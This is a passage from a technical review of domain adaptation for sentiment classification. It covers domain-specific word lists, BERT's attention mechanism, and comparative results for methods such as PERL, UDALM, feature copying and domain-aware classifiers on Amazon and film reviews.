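The 18 points are good evidence that a few wrong entries can ruin the scores of sentences that contain them. The general list's accuracy on those sentences was only 11 points better than chance. Mudinas and colleagues' results, 1.6 points for kitchen appliances and 6.3 for films, are a better guide to the effect on a whole collection of reviews, although their fitted lists came from a different method.

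SentProp's list did surprisingly well given how few wrong entries it had found. It holds about twice as many words as the general list, so it scores more of the words in each sentence, but it has errors of its own, such as marking "product" as positive. Over all 925 sentences, the corrected list got 28 more right than SentProp's, a lead of 3 points, though SentProp's did better on films. Combining the two lists raised the average by less than a point over the corrected list alone.

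### How common are polarity flips?

The largest set of domain lists comes from Islam and colleagues, who used 142.8 million Amazon reviews from 24 product categories. For each category, they trained a linear classifier to separate positive from negative reviews and used each word's weight as its score. They then trained a neural network to predict these scores from general-purpose GloVe vectors, so that they could also score words too rare in the reviews to have reliable weights. Each list contains 2.2 million words.

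Islam and colleagues call the differences between domains substantial, but they don't count the words whose sentiment flips. Their heat map of correlations between the 24 lists shows that those for books, music and video games resemble one another, as do those for pet supplies, groceries and kitchen goods.

Counting words with opposite signs in the published lists would be unreliable, because the scores don't seem to be on the same scale. If a score beyond ±0.2 counts as an opinion, as in Islam and colleagues' table, the video game list has 1,015,866 opinion words and the garden list has 4,179. The first figure would mean that almost half of all English word forms express an opinion about video games, which is implausible. A count of flips between two such lists would mostly reflect the scores each list gives neutral words.

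Their test on IMDB film reviews raises a similar doubt. The lists for almost all of the 24 categories did better than general-purpose lists. Those for categories close to films did best, as domain fitting predicts. But lists for products unrelated to films also beat the general-purpose ones, so part of the improvement must come from something else, such as having learned from millions of rated reviews.

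Wang and colleagues confirmed 12 to 15 changed words per domain in a list of 6,789, or about 0.2%, which is a minimum because nobody searched the rest of the list. Hamilton and colleagues built lists from 150 years of American English and found that more than 5% of opinion words switched polarity completely between 1850–1880 and 1970–2000. "Lean" went from weak to muscular, and "pathetic" from passionate to inadequate. If moves to and from neutral count, more than 25% of all words changed their label. Hamilton's figures measure change over time, not between product categories, and some of the switches are probably errors, because SentProp put about one in six pairs of positive and negative words in the wrong order on historical text.

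The number of misleading entries in a word list also doesn't measure how much error they cause. "Cold" is one entry among thousands, but it occurs constantly in fridge reviews. Loughran and McDonald's 25 words show how large this difference can be.

### Word lists from language models

Word lists are still popular despite the arrival of language models, at least in finance. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes their popularity to low cost and transparency, but notes that models that process whole sentences generally do better on benchmarks because lists ignore word order and context.

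Some researchers use language models to build the lists. Wu, Qiu and Jia (2025), in *Constructing a domain-specific sentiment lexicon for agricultural product reviews*, combined BERT with SO-PMI, a form of Turney's association score that can use several positive and several negative seed words. Xu, Liu and Liu (2025), in *An Adaptive Methodology for Constructing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons*, worked on Chinese social media and identified sparse data as a common cause of errors in automatic lists. Sparse data also gave SentProp its advantage over Densifier on company reports.

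A chatbot could in principle rate how positive a word is without any text from the domain, and several recent studies have asked chatbots for such ratings. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of how pleasant images are correlated at 0.89 with people's, and the results for words were similar. Its answers varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person. The spread of its repeated answers would therefore understate how much readers disagree about a word, which is the kind of uncertainty that matters for "soft".

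These ratings are general because the prompt in *Machine individuality* (2026) gives the model a word without context. It asks how positive the word is from 0 to 3, then asks separately how negative it is. Since the prompt doesn't mention blenders, a model is likely to rate "crush" as most English speakers would, which reproduces the error in the general list. The separate scales do at least allow a word to be rated both positive and negative.

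A single averaged rating cannot show that a word is positive in one domain and negative in another. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) computes one of its two estimates by multiplying each number on the rating scale by the probability the model gives it, then adding the results. Suppose a model rates "lightweight" from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), and puts half of its probability on 2 because of novels and half on 8 because of cameras. The estimate is 5, the same as for a neutral word like "table". Naming the domain in the question would separate the two cases, and Wang and colleagues' procedure, in which two judges read sentences containing the word, could check the answers. The judges would need to see a random sample of the list as well as the words the model flags, or they would again miss every error the model did not flag.

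## BERT on reviews from unfamiliar domains

Unlike a word list or a set of static vectors, BERT can represent "lightweight" differently in each review. Google also pretrained it on more than three billion words of books and encyclopedia articles. Both advantages should reduce its errors on unfamiliar domains. By 2020, researchers were asking whether adaptation methods designed for weaker classifiers still helped BERT.

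### How BERT computes a vector for "lightweight"

BERT splits a text into pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000. A common word is usually one piece, but a rarer one may become several, so "forgettable" might become "forget" and "table". Each piece starts with a fixed vector of 768 numbers, adjusted for its position in the text. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which mixes information between the pieces.

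The mixing step is *attention*, and a *transformer* is a network built around it. For each piece $i$, the model multiplies the current vector $h_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $u_i$. It compares the query with the key of every piece $j$ in the text, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted average of the values to the old vector:

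$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m}e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad h_i'=h_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,u_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query vector, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the dot products from growing with $d$. Each layer runs this computation 12 times in parallel with different matrices. A small network then transforms each piece's new vector separately.

One such layer is enough for the four two-word reviews that defeat every averaging classifier, in which "lightweight camera" and "unpredictable plot" are praise and the opposite pairings are complaints. Suppose the starting vectors are (1, 0) for "lightweight", (−1, 0) for "unpredictable", (0, −1) for "camera" and (0, 1) for "plot", and that each value is the same as the vector. Suppose also that the adjective's scaled dot product is 4 with the noun and 0 with itself. The noun then gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4+1)$,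 or 0.982, and the adjective gets 0.018. "Lightweight" becomes (1.018, 0.982) beside "plot" and (1.018, −0.982) beside "camera". If the small network turns a vector $(a, b)$ into

$$\max(0,\,a-b)+\max(0,\,b-a)-1$$

the result is −0.96 for "lightweight plot" and +1 for "lightweight camera". For "unpredictable" it is +1 beside "plot" and −0.96 beside "camera". Attention copies the noun into the adjective's vector, and the $\max$ terms let the same noun push the two adjectives in opposite directions. A plain sum can't do that.

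BERT has about 110 million weights, all of them set during training. *UDALM* (Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2021) summarises the procedure. The program selects 15% of the pieces at random and makes the model predict them from the others. It replaces 80% of the selected pieces with a blank marker and 10% with a random piece, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. To build a sentiment classifier, researchers add an output layer and then usually adjust all the weights using labelled reviews, which is called *fine-tuning*.

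### Which errors a sentence can correct

Context helps most when a word's sense shifts between domains. In "the apple was bruised" and "Apple replaced the battery", the surrounding words show which sense applies, so BERT can give "apple" a different vector in each sentence.

Pretraining helps with much of the missing-word problem. The book reviews used to fine-tune a classifier may not contain "rust", but the word occurs in BERT's general training text near words for damage and decay. Its vector can therefore resemble those of complaints that do occur in book reviews. Words for new products, or slang from one hobby, may still be too rare in the general text for pretraining to help.

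Words that change polarity between domains are harder for BERT. Attention can use the noun in "unpredictable steering" to interpret the adjective, but a review that says only "very lightweight" doesn't mention what is being reviewed.

Fine-tuning can also teach the classifier a wrong rule when the text is clear. Suppose every labelled review is about a camera. The rules "the word 'lightweight' is praise" and "low physical weight is praise" fit these reviews equally well, so the labels can't determine which one the classifier learns. The two rules give different predictions only on film reviews. Pretraining may favour the second rule, since the vectors already reflect the two senses of the word, but it doesn't guarantee it. If the training set also included DVD reviews, the first rule would cause errors on them, which is one reason to train on several domains.

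### Are BERT's vectors for praise and blame different?

BERT learns by predicting words from their context, so it could share the weakness of static vectors, which place "good" near "bad". Zhu and Mao (2025), in *Domain Lexical Knowledge-based Word Embedding Learning for Text Classification under Small Data*, tested this by entering words from a list of opinion words into BERT one at a time. The average cosine similarity was 0.6668 between two positive words, 0.6881 between two negative words, and 0.6685 between a positive and a negative word. A word's overall similarity to other words is therefore, by itself, almost no help in determining its polarity.

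The vectors could still encode polarity. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance between the average positive vector and the average negative one is 0.6668 + 0.6881 − 2 × 0.6685, or about 0.018, so the two averages are 0.13 apart. A typical positive word is 0.58 from its own group's average, but that distance is spread over 768 dimensions. If it were spread evenly, the words would vary by only about 0.02 along the line joining the two averages, and a linear classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly. Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the separation is probably much worse, though the three average similarities aren't enough to calculate how much.

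The words also had no sentence around them, so the measurement leaves out BERT's use of context, which distinguishes it from static vectors. Zhu and Mao do give some examples in context. "Enjoyable" and "dull" have a similarity of 0.7764 when each ends the sentence "the film was immensely…", but "enjoyable" in that sentence has a similarity of only 0.4770 to "enjoyable" in a recommendation for younger children. The surrounding words can evidently affect a vector more than polarity does. These are a few chosen pairs from BERT before fine-tuning, which adjusts the vectors to separate positive reviews from negative ones.

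### Three domains for training and a fourth for testing

In *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wright and Augenstein (2020) asked whether two popular adaptation methods still help a pretrained transformer. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 67 million weights, on three of the four Amazon domains and tested it on the fourth, repeating this with each domain as the target. The study is also a chapter of Wright's doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022).

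One of the methods was *domain-adversarial training*. A second classifier, the domain classifier, tries to tell from the model's vectors which domain a review comes from. Training improves the domain classifier, but also changes the model underneath to make that classifier fail. If $L_{\text{sent}}$ is the loss on sentiment labels and $L_{\text{dom}}$ the domain classifier's loss, the model's weights move to reduce

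$$L_{\text{sent}}-\rho\,L_{\text{dom}}$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the adversarial part. In practice, the program computes the usual corrections for the domain classifier and reverses their sign before they reach the model. The method needs no sentiment labels from the target domain. Wright and Augenstein supplied the text of the 2,000 test reviews without their ratings.

This is meant to reduce the distance between domains that appears in the 2010 error bound, but the model may lose information it needs. Suppose raising one weight by a unit makes the model more sensitive to words like "camera" and "plot", which lowers the sentiment loss by 0.2 and the domain loss by 0.5. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the combined change is −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, so training raises the weight. With $\rho$ at 1, the change is −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, so training lowers the weight, even though sentiment predictions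 get worse. Wright and Augenstein used a very mild $\rho$ of 0.003.

The other method was a *mixture of experts*. One copy of the model specialises in each source domain, and a shared copy learns from all three. Each copy estimates the probability that a review is positive, and the program combines the estimates. Suppose the DVD expert gives a book review 0.9, the electronics expert 0.4, the kitchen expert 0.45 and the shared model 0.8. The plain average is 0.64. Another version drops the shared model and weights each expert by how much the review resembles its domain. With weights of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the estimate rises to 0.83. Wright and Augenstein also tried fixed weights chosen on validation reviews and an attention step that computes new weights for every review.

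The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The first two rows are networks from 2018 that didn't use a pretrained transformer.

| Method | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen | Books | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experts with adversarial training | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| Earlier mixture of experts | 87.7 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| DistilBERT, no adaptation | 89.1 | 89.8 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
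| Adversarial training at the last layer | 88.3 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Adversarial training at a middle layer | 89.0 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Separately trained experts, averaged | 88.9 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Experts weighted by attention | 88.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Experts weighted by domain similarity | 87.8 | 89.2 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 88.8 |

Adversarial training made almost no difference. Averaging the experts gained half a point, or about 40 reviews out of 8,000, but required four models instead of one. More elaborate weights did no better than the plain average, and weighting by domain similarity did worse than no adaptation. With full-size BERT, the unadapted model reached 91.0%, and adversarial training lowered this to 90.6% or 90.8%. Using the larger model gained three times as much as the best adaptation method.

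There was also little transfer loss to recover. DistilBERT was 91.7% accurate on validation reviews from its training domains and 89.5% accurate on the unseen domain. Each domain was a source in three rounds and the target in one, so the 2.2-point gap roughly estimates the transfer loss. The estimate is probably a little high, because the validation reviews were also used to choose the training settings. The logistic regression classifiers in *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* lost up to 10 points between Amazon domains.

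Wright and Augenstein conclude that large pretrained transformers are already fairly robust across domains. Plots of the vectors suggest that adversarial training sometimes mixed the domains more thoroughly, but this didn't reliably improve accuracy. To explain the experts' results, they point out that DistilBERT experts agreed with each other much more than experts built from small convolutional networks on static vectors. If all the experts give the same answer, no choice of weights can change the result. They suggest that pretraining leaves each expert close to its starting point, so all of them learn similar classifiers.

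Some of that agreement follows from accuracy alone. If two classifiers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of reviews. At 79% accuracy, roughly that of the convolutional networks, they agree on only 67%. Comparing the experts only on reviews that at least one gets wrong would better test whether pretraining makes their errors similar.

The study also tested rumour detection on tweets about five news events. Training experts together and averaging them raised $F_1$ from 62.3 to 64.1, while adversarial training lowered it slightly. Experts may help more when the task is harder, although rumours and product reviews differ in many other ways.

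### PERL: hiding the pivots

Ben-David, Rabinovitz and Reichart (2020) reported much larger gains in the same year with *PERL*, which combines BERT with the pivots of structural correspondence learning. (This is Eyal Ben-David, not Shai Ben-David, who worked on the error bound.) PERL first picks 100 to 500 pivots by frequency and source ratings, as the 2007 Amazon study did. It then continues BERT's pretraining on unlabelled reviews from both domains, with two changes.

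Standard pretraining hides every piece with the same probability. PERL hides pivots with a probability of 0.5 and other words with a probability of 0.1. In a ten-word sentence with one pivot, 36% of the hidden words are therefore pivots on average, instead of 10%. The prediction task also changes, because the model no longer has to choose among 30,000 pieces. It only has to identify which pivot is missing, or decide that the hidden word isn't a pivot. Each of these options $j$ gets a score $s_j=g(h)\cdot r_j$, where $h$ is the model's vector at the hidden position, $g$ is a small learned transformation and $r_j$ is the option's own vector. With $n$ pivots numbered from 1, and option 0 for "not a pivot", the probability of option $j$ is

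$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_1}+\cdots+e^{s_n}}$$

The model has to use words such as "durable" to predict a missing "excellent" in a kitchen review. A variant called R-PERL keeps the pivots' vectors at the values BERT learned in pretraining, so that "sad" and "unhappy" count as similar answers.

Finally, PERL freezes the model and trains a small classifier on top of it, using labelled source reviews. Across the twelve Amazon pairs, average accuracy was 80.2% with ordinary BERT, 84.1% after standard further pretraining, 86.9% with PERL and 87.5% with R-PERL. The gains were larger between Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews, where the average over four pairs rose from 74.2% to 84.7%.

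Not all of R-PERL's gain comes from connecting domains. Ben-David and colleagues also trained and tested on IMDB reviews alone, and with 100 labelled reviews R-PERL raised accuracy from 67.9% to 83.9%. With 20,000 labels, the gain shrank to 6.4 points. Hiding opinion words seems to make the model's vectors more useful for sentiment in general.

Another test gives a rough idea of how much unreliable pivots lower accuracy. When Ben-David and colleagues chose pivots using the ratings of the target reviews, which a real user wouldn't have, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.9 points on the four pairs they tried. Words like "lightweight", which qualify as pivots based on camera ratings but reverse sentiment in film reviews, can account for only part of that gain. Choosing pivots at random from frequent words was far more harmful. For the books-to-electronics pair, it lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 79.7%.

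PERL was compared with a weak baseline. Ordinary BERT reached only 80.2% because it was frozen while the classifier learned from the ratings. Karouzos and colleagues trained the whole model on the ratings and got 89.9% on the same twelve domain pairs without adaptation, 2.4 points more than R-PERL. The table combines the two papers' averages.

| Method | Model during sentiment training | Mean accuracy |
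|---|---|---|
| BERT, no adaptation | frozen | 80.2 |
| Further pretraining, then classifier | frozen | 84.1 |
| PERL | frozen | 86.9 |
| R-PERL | frozen | 87.5 |
| BERT, no adaptation | adjusted | 89.9 |
| Further pretraining, then adversarial training | adjusted | 87.7 |
| Further pretraining, then classifier | adjusted | 90.8 |
| UDALM | adjusted | 91.7 |

Adversarial training did worse than no adaptation on all twelve domain pairs, and its results varied more from run to run. Karouzos and colleagues tried several strengths of it and still found it unstable. They also noticed that the model could satisfy the adversarial objective by consistently swapping the two domain labels, which still separates the domains perfectly.

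### More pretraining on reviews

The methods that kept helping, by smaller amounts, all had the model predict missing words in the target domain's text. UDALM does so twice. It first continues BERT's pretraining on unlabelled target reviews. Then, while the model learns sentiment from source ratings, it must go on predicting hidden words in target reviews. The program minimises

$$\lambda L_{\text{sent}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{mask}}$$

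where $L_{\text{mask}}$ is the loss on the hidden words and $\lambda$ is the share of source reviews in each batch. Karouzos and colleagues used eight target reviews for every source review, so $\lambda$ was 1/9. Keeping the second task was worth about one point over pretraining alone, perhaps because it stops the model from settling too firmly into the source domain's habits.

UDALM had the lowest error of the methods tested, but it didn't make the domains much harder to tell apart than ordinary BERT did. Adversarial training brought the domains closer together but had the highest error. These results are consistent with the 2010 bound, which is only an upper limit on the error, so the error need not fall when one of the bound's terms does.

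Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested further pretraining on a much larger scale. They took RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on over 160 gigabytes of text, and continued its pretraining on 24.75 million Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned it to predict the sentiment of IMDB reviews and, as a second task, whether customers found an Amazon review helpful. The scores are macro $F_1$.

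| Extra pretraining | IMDB sentiment | Review helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 65.1 |
| Biomedical papers | 94.1 | 65.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 95.4 | 66.5 |
| The task's own text, without labels | 95.5 | 68.5 |
| Amazon reviews, then the task's own text | 95.6 | 68.7 |

Further pretraining raised sentiment scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points. RoBERTa's training text already shared much of its vocabulary with reviews, which probably left little to learn. On computer science papers, whose vocabulary was less familiar, further pretraining raised the score for classifying citations from 63.0 to 75.4. The biomedical row shows that extra text on the wrong subject can lower scores. These results don't test transfer, because in both review tasks the labelled reviews and the test reviews came from the same domain. They show that familiarity with a domain's language helps a classifier that already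 has that domain's labels.

In *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024) tested transfer between domains with T5, a model that answers by generating words, on 20 source-target pairs from five Amazon domains. Further pretraining on source and target text averaged 89.3%, and a method that pushes the two domains' vectors together averaged 89.0%. The averages are too close to separate the methods, but further pretraining varied less across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points compared with 2.2. A model trained on ratings from both domains reached 92.7%, more than three points above either method.

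A T5 classifier trained on clothing reviews and tested on film reviews reached 76.5% accuracy after extra pretraining on clothing text, 82.3% after extra pretraining on film text, and 83.3% after both. Its accuracy on clothing reviews stayed near 93% in all three cases. So pretraining on text from the target domain still helped, even after T5's broad original training.

Uppaal and colleagues think predicting hidden words teaches a model sentiment indirectly. If a sentence calls a film "a fascinating watch" and the verb after "I really" is hidden, the model has to use "fascinating" to predict a verb like "loved". Training on film text in this way could also lead the model to associate "lightweight" with "forgettable". But this training uses no film ratings, so a sentiment classifier trained on camera reviews may not use what the model has learned.

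### Adaptation in 2026

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) returned to this question in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, using newer models that turn a text into a single vector. These included three versions of Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights, and FinBERT, a BERT model with extra pretraining on financial text. They froze each model and trained a small network on top using Amazon and Yelp reviews. They compared plain training with adversarial training, a method that matches the two domains' statistics, and *contrastive* training, which pulls together source reviews with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels.

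On 872 sentences from film reviews, no method improved macro $F_1$ by more than 0.003 over plain training, and some lowered it by up to 0.028. The paper's text gives a spread of at most 0.006 for each model, but its table shows larger drops. Film reviews are evidently close enough to product and restaurant reviews for these models to transfer with plain training alone.

Financial news was different. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.309 with plain training and 0.637 with adversarial training and matched statistics combined. A classifier that labels every item negative would score 0.28 on this test, so the plainly trained model probably labeled most of the news negative, and the gain may come largely from correcting that bias. FinBERT scored 0.902 with plain training, 0.796 with adversarial training and 0.978 with contrastive training. Tran and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removed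 the financial knowledge that made FinBERT useful.

The financial test has only 93 items, so each one changes accuracy by about one percentage point, and most of the figures come from a single run. The largest Qwen model averaged between 0.33 and 0.43 when trained directly for financial news, but scored 0.944 when the small network was first adapted to film reviews. Differences this large are better evidence that results depend on the training procedure than that any one method suits a distant domain.

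## Telling the model which domain a review comes from

An averaging classifier misjudges "lightweight" because it gives the word the same value for cameras and films. If each review is labeled with its domain, the classifier can learn a separate value for each domain. The simplest way to do this dates from 2007 and needs no word vectors. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009) changes how the program represents the data and keeps the learning algorithm the same.

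### Copying every feature

Let $x$ be the list of numbers that describes a review, such as ones and zeros for the words it contains. Daumé's method makes room for three copies of the list, one shared by both domains, one for the source and one for the target. A source review fills the shared copy and the source copy, and a target review fills the shared copy and the target copy:

$$\Phi^s(x)=(x,\;x,\;\mathbf 0),\qquad \Phi^t(x)=(x,\;\mathbf 0,\;x)$$

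Suppose the vocabulary is "great" and "lightweight", with electronics as the source and films as the target. A camera review that contains only "lightweight" is (0, 1), which becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), with the shared copy first, then the electronics copy, then the film copy. A film review with the same word becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). An ordinary linear classifier learns six weights instead of two. It can give "lightweight" a weight of 0 in the shared copy, +1 in the electronics copy and −1 in the film copy, so the word adds 1 to the score of a camera review and subtracts 1 from the score of a film review.

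The classifier arrives at these values because training penalises large weights. Let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be a word's total weight in the source and in the target, and let $g$ be its weight in the shared copy. The source copy must then supply $w_s-g$ and the target copy $w_t-g$. The penalty is the sum of the three squares, and it is smallest when $g=(w_s+w_t)/3$:

$$\min_g\big[g^2+(w_s-g)^2+(w_t-g)^2\big]=\tfrac13\big[w_s^2+w_t^2+(w_s-w_t)^2\big]$$

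For "lightweight", whose total weight is +1 in one domain and −1 in the other, the best shared weight is 0 and the penalty is 2. For "great", whose total weight is +1 in both domains, the best shared weight is 2/3, each domain's copy adds 1/3, and the penalty is 2/3. The penalty for a flip is therefore three times the penalty for agreement, so the classifier will learn a flip only if the labelled reviews support it.

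Telling the model the domain also deals with the two-word reviews that a single averaging classifier misclassifies, since "lightweight" and "unpredictable" can each switch between positive and negative from cameras to films.

This method needs labelled reviews from the target domain that contain the word. If "lightweight" never occurs in the labelled film reviews, the weight on its film copy stays at 0. To reach +1 for cameras with the smallest weights, the model puts half in the shared copy and half in the electronics copy, so the word counts as +0.5 in film reviews, where it is an insult. If 1% of film reviews contain the word, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of not containing it at all.

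Daumé tested feature copying on labelling tasks such as finding names and marking parts of speech, not on sentiment. It was best, or statistically tied for best, in 12 of 20 tests. The table shows error rates in per cent for three of them.

| Test | Source labels only | Target labels only | Both pooled | Feature copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, newspaper to biomedical abstracts | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.61 |
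| Names in telephone conversations | 2.08 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Phrases in one section of the Brown corpus | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 4.89 |

The last row is typical of the eight tests the method lost, all on sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of general English. In each, a classifier trained on the source alone beat one trained on the target alone. Daumé suspects that the domains were too similar to be worth separating. The same may be true of book and DVD reviews, since a few hundred labels from one probably help less than thousands from the other.

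The learned weights show that the classifier separated word meanings by domain. By default it treated "bush" as a person's name, because the word rarely referred to a plant in most of the texts. The weights for "bush" were different in telephone conversations, where people did talk about plants.

With more than two domains, the method adds one copy for each domain, so four Amazon domains and 10,000 words would need 50,000 weights, including the shared ones. "Lightweight" would again have a shared weight of 0 because it is positive in two domains and negative in the other two, and the classifier would have to learn its sentiment separately for each domain. The common and specific vectors of Shi and colleagues have the same problem. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) extends the split between shared and domain-specific weights to neural networks.

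*Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) presents a later method that needs no labels from the target domain. It transforms the source features so that their correlations match those of the target, then trains an ordinary classifier on them. But correlations between words can't show that a word has switched between positive and negative, because they are computed without ratings.

### What the best single classifier loses

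Feature copying needs labels from every domain in which it will be used. Zhu and colleagues ask whether knowing the domain can also help on one that has no labels. They assume the classifier has some description of it, such as a category name or a sample of its unrated text. Their guaranteed gain under posterior drift, $\gamma\epsilon/2$, follows from a more exact result. Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ be the error rate of the best classifier that has only the text $x$, and $R_{\text{DI}}$ that of the best one that also has the description $m$. Then

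$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,m)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{differ}}\big]\;\le\;R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\;\le\;P(\text{differ})$$

Here $\gamma(x,m)$ is the gap in probability between the two most likely labels, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{differ}}$ is 1 if the two classifiers give different answers and 0 otherwise.

The proof compares the two classifiers one review at a time. Their accuracy can differ only on reviews where they give different labels. On those reviews, the informed classifier gives the most likely label for that domain and the other gives, at best, the second most likely. The other classifier's probability of error is therefore higher by at least $\gamma(x,m)$ and at most 1.

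In the invented case of 100 reviews that say only "very lightweight", 90 about cameras and 10 about novels, the two classifiers disagree only on the novel reviews. They disagree with probability 0.1 and the gap between the labels is 0.8, so the loss is between 8 and 10 points. It is 8, because the lower limit is exact when there are only two labels.

Zhu and colleagues added the domain description to the input as text and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the combination. They tested this on two collections of sentiment labels, treating people as the domains.

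In the first dataset, volunteers or paid annotators rated sentences on a five-point scale. The training data has 59,235 labels from 1,481 people, and the description is a twelve-entry profile of the annotator, including age, region, income, education and politics. The second is *Amazon-WILDS*, a benchmark of product reviews with one to five stars. Its training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 customers, and its test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other customers. Here the description is a sample of 20 other reviews by the same customer, without their ratings.

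The table shows accuracy in per cent. The frozen classifiers use fixed vectors from a BERT model already trained on sentiment in several languages, and learn only a final step. For Amazon-WILDS, they represent each customer by the average vector of all that customer's reviews.

| Data | Classifier | Text only | Text and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Frozen vectors, linear | 43.1 | 43.9 |
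| Annotators | Frozen vectors, small neural network | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| Annotators | Fine-tuned BERT | 49.1 | 90.5 |
| Amazon customers | Frozen vectors, linear | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| Amazon customers | Frozen vectors, small neural network | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| Amazon customers | Fine-tuned model for long texts | 72.2 | 73.4 |

Describing the domain to the model raised accuracy by up to 41 points on the first collection and by about one point on the second. The one-point gain is uncertain for the fine-tuned model, since its text-only accuracy had a spread of 1.1 points over three runs.

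A linear classifier adds a fixed amount for each profile and another for each sentence, so it can learn that some people are more generous than others but not that two people read the same words differently. The linear rows show a gain of less than a point on the annotator data. The neural network can let the profile change the effect of the sentence, and it gained almost 30 points.

Methods that use the domain only during training did no better than ignoring it. Three of them, including a neural version of the correlation-matching method, scored between 48.1% and 49.1% on the annotator data. A fourth trains a separate output layer for each annotator and uses the profiles to weight their answers. It scored 54.2%, perhaps limited by having only about 40 labels per annotator.

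### Why the gain was large for annotators and small for customers

The two collections differ in how often the same text has conflicting labels. In the first, four or five people rated each sentence, and they often disagreed. No more than two of the five annotators agreed about the sentence on old people's appearance, so a classifier given only the sentence can match at most two of them. In Amazon-WILDS, the customer who wrote each review also chose its star rating, so the text is that customer's own account of the rating. Few reviews have the same text, apart from very short ones such as "Great product".

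A person's unrated reviews show what they buy and how they write, but may reveal little about whether they give four or five stars when satisfied.

Another difference is that the same people appear to have supplied both the training and test labels, which makes the 90.5% hard to interpret. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports this overlap in its split of the same annotator data. Zhu and colleagues report the same numbers of labels and annotators, so they appear to have used the same split. With twelve entries, many profiles probably belong to only one person, and the model could then use a profile to identify that person and learn their labelling habits.

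Deng and colleagues gave each annotator a learned vector and a second vector that averages the labels the person had chosen before. With BERT, this raised accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6% on people in the training data. They also trained on 70% of the annotators and tested on the rest. In that test, the vectors lowered accuracy from 43.9% with text alone to between 37.0% and 40.8%, because the program had learned nothing about the new people.

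A written profile should work better for people the model has not seen, because the model can still interpret "age 70". Zhu and colleagues' accuracy is also 26 points above the 64.6%, and it isn't clear why, since a profile contains less information than a person's identity. A run with entirely new annotators would show how much of the gain comes from interpreting the profile.

### From people to product categories

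Neither experiment measures how much a classifier would gain from knowing the product category. Product reviews are more like Amazon-WILDS than the annotator data, because customers rate the products they write about, and most reviews make clear whether the product is a camera or a novel.

A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests how much accuracy a classifier could gain from knowing the category. Suppose 2% of reviews depend on a word whose polarity flips between categories and don't reveal which category they belong to. Suppose also that a classifier without the category chooses the wrong polarity for half of these reviews, and that the right polarity matches the label 80 percentage points more often than the wrong one. Knowing the category would then raise accuracy by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8 percentage points. That gain is hard to detect over all reviews, even though the classifier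 was choosing the wrong polarity for half of the reviews where the category matters.

Zhu and colleagues' image experiment shows a similar effect. Models trained on three of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) had to name the objects in images of the fourth. Telling them the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% for one small model, but one large model scored 98.6% either way. A strong enough model doesn't need to be told the style because it is visible in the picture. Similarly, a camera review that mentions the lens reveals its domain, but one that says only "very lightweight" doesn't, so a model may still need to be told.

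Categories have a practical advantage over people because a shop always knows which product a review is for. A category also has a name, and a pretrained model has learned something about tripods before anyone labels a tripod review. A program that represents each category by a number instead has to learn about the category from scratch, as with the vectors for unknown annotators.

### Language models without training on reviews

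Large language models can classify a review from a written instruction without any labelled examples, which researchers call *zero-shot* classification. The instruction can name the domain, or the model can infer it from the review, as in most recent tests.

Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, gave three commercial models 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews in February 2026. They asked only whether each review was positive or negative, without mentioning the product. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were between 95.4% and 96.8% accurate in both languages, compared with 92.2% in French and 88.4% in Japanese for a smaller multilingual model. Newer versions have since replaced all three commercial models, so these scores describe early 2026.

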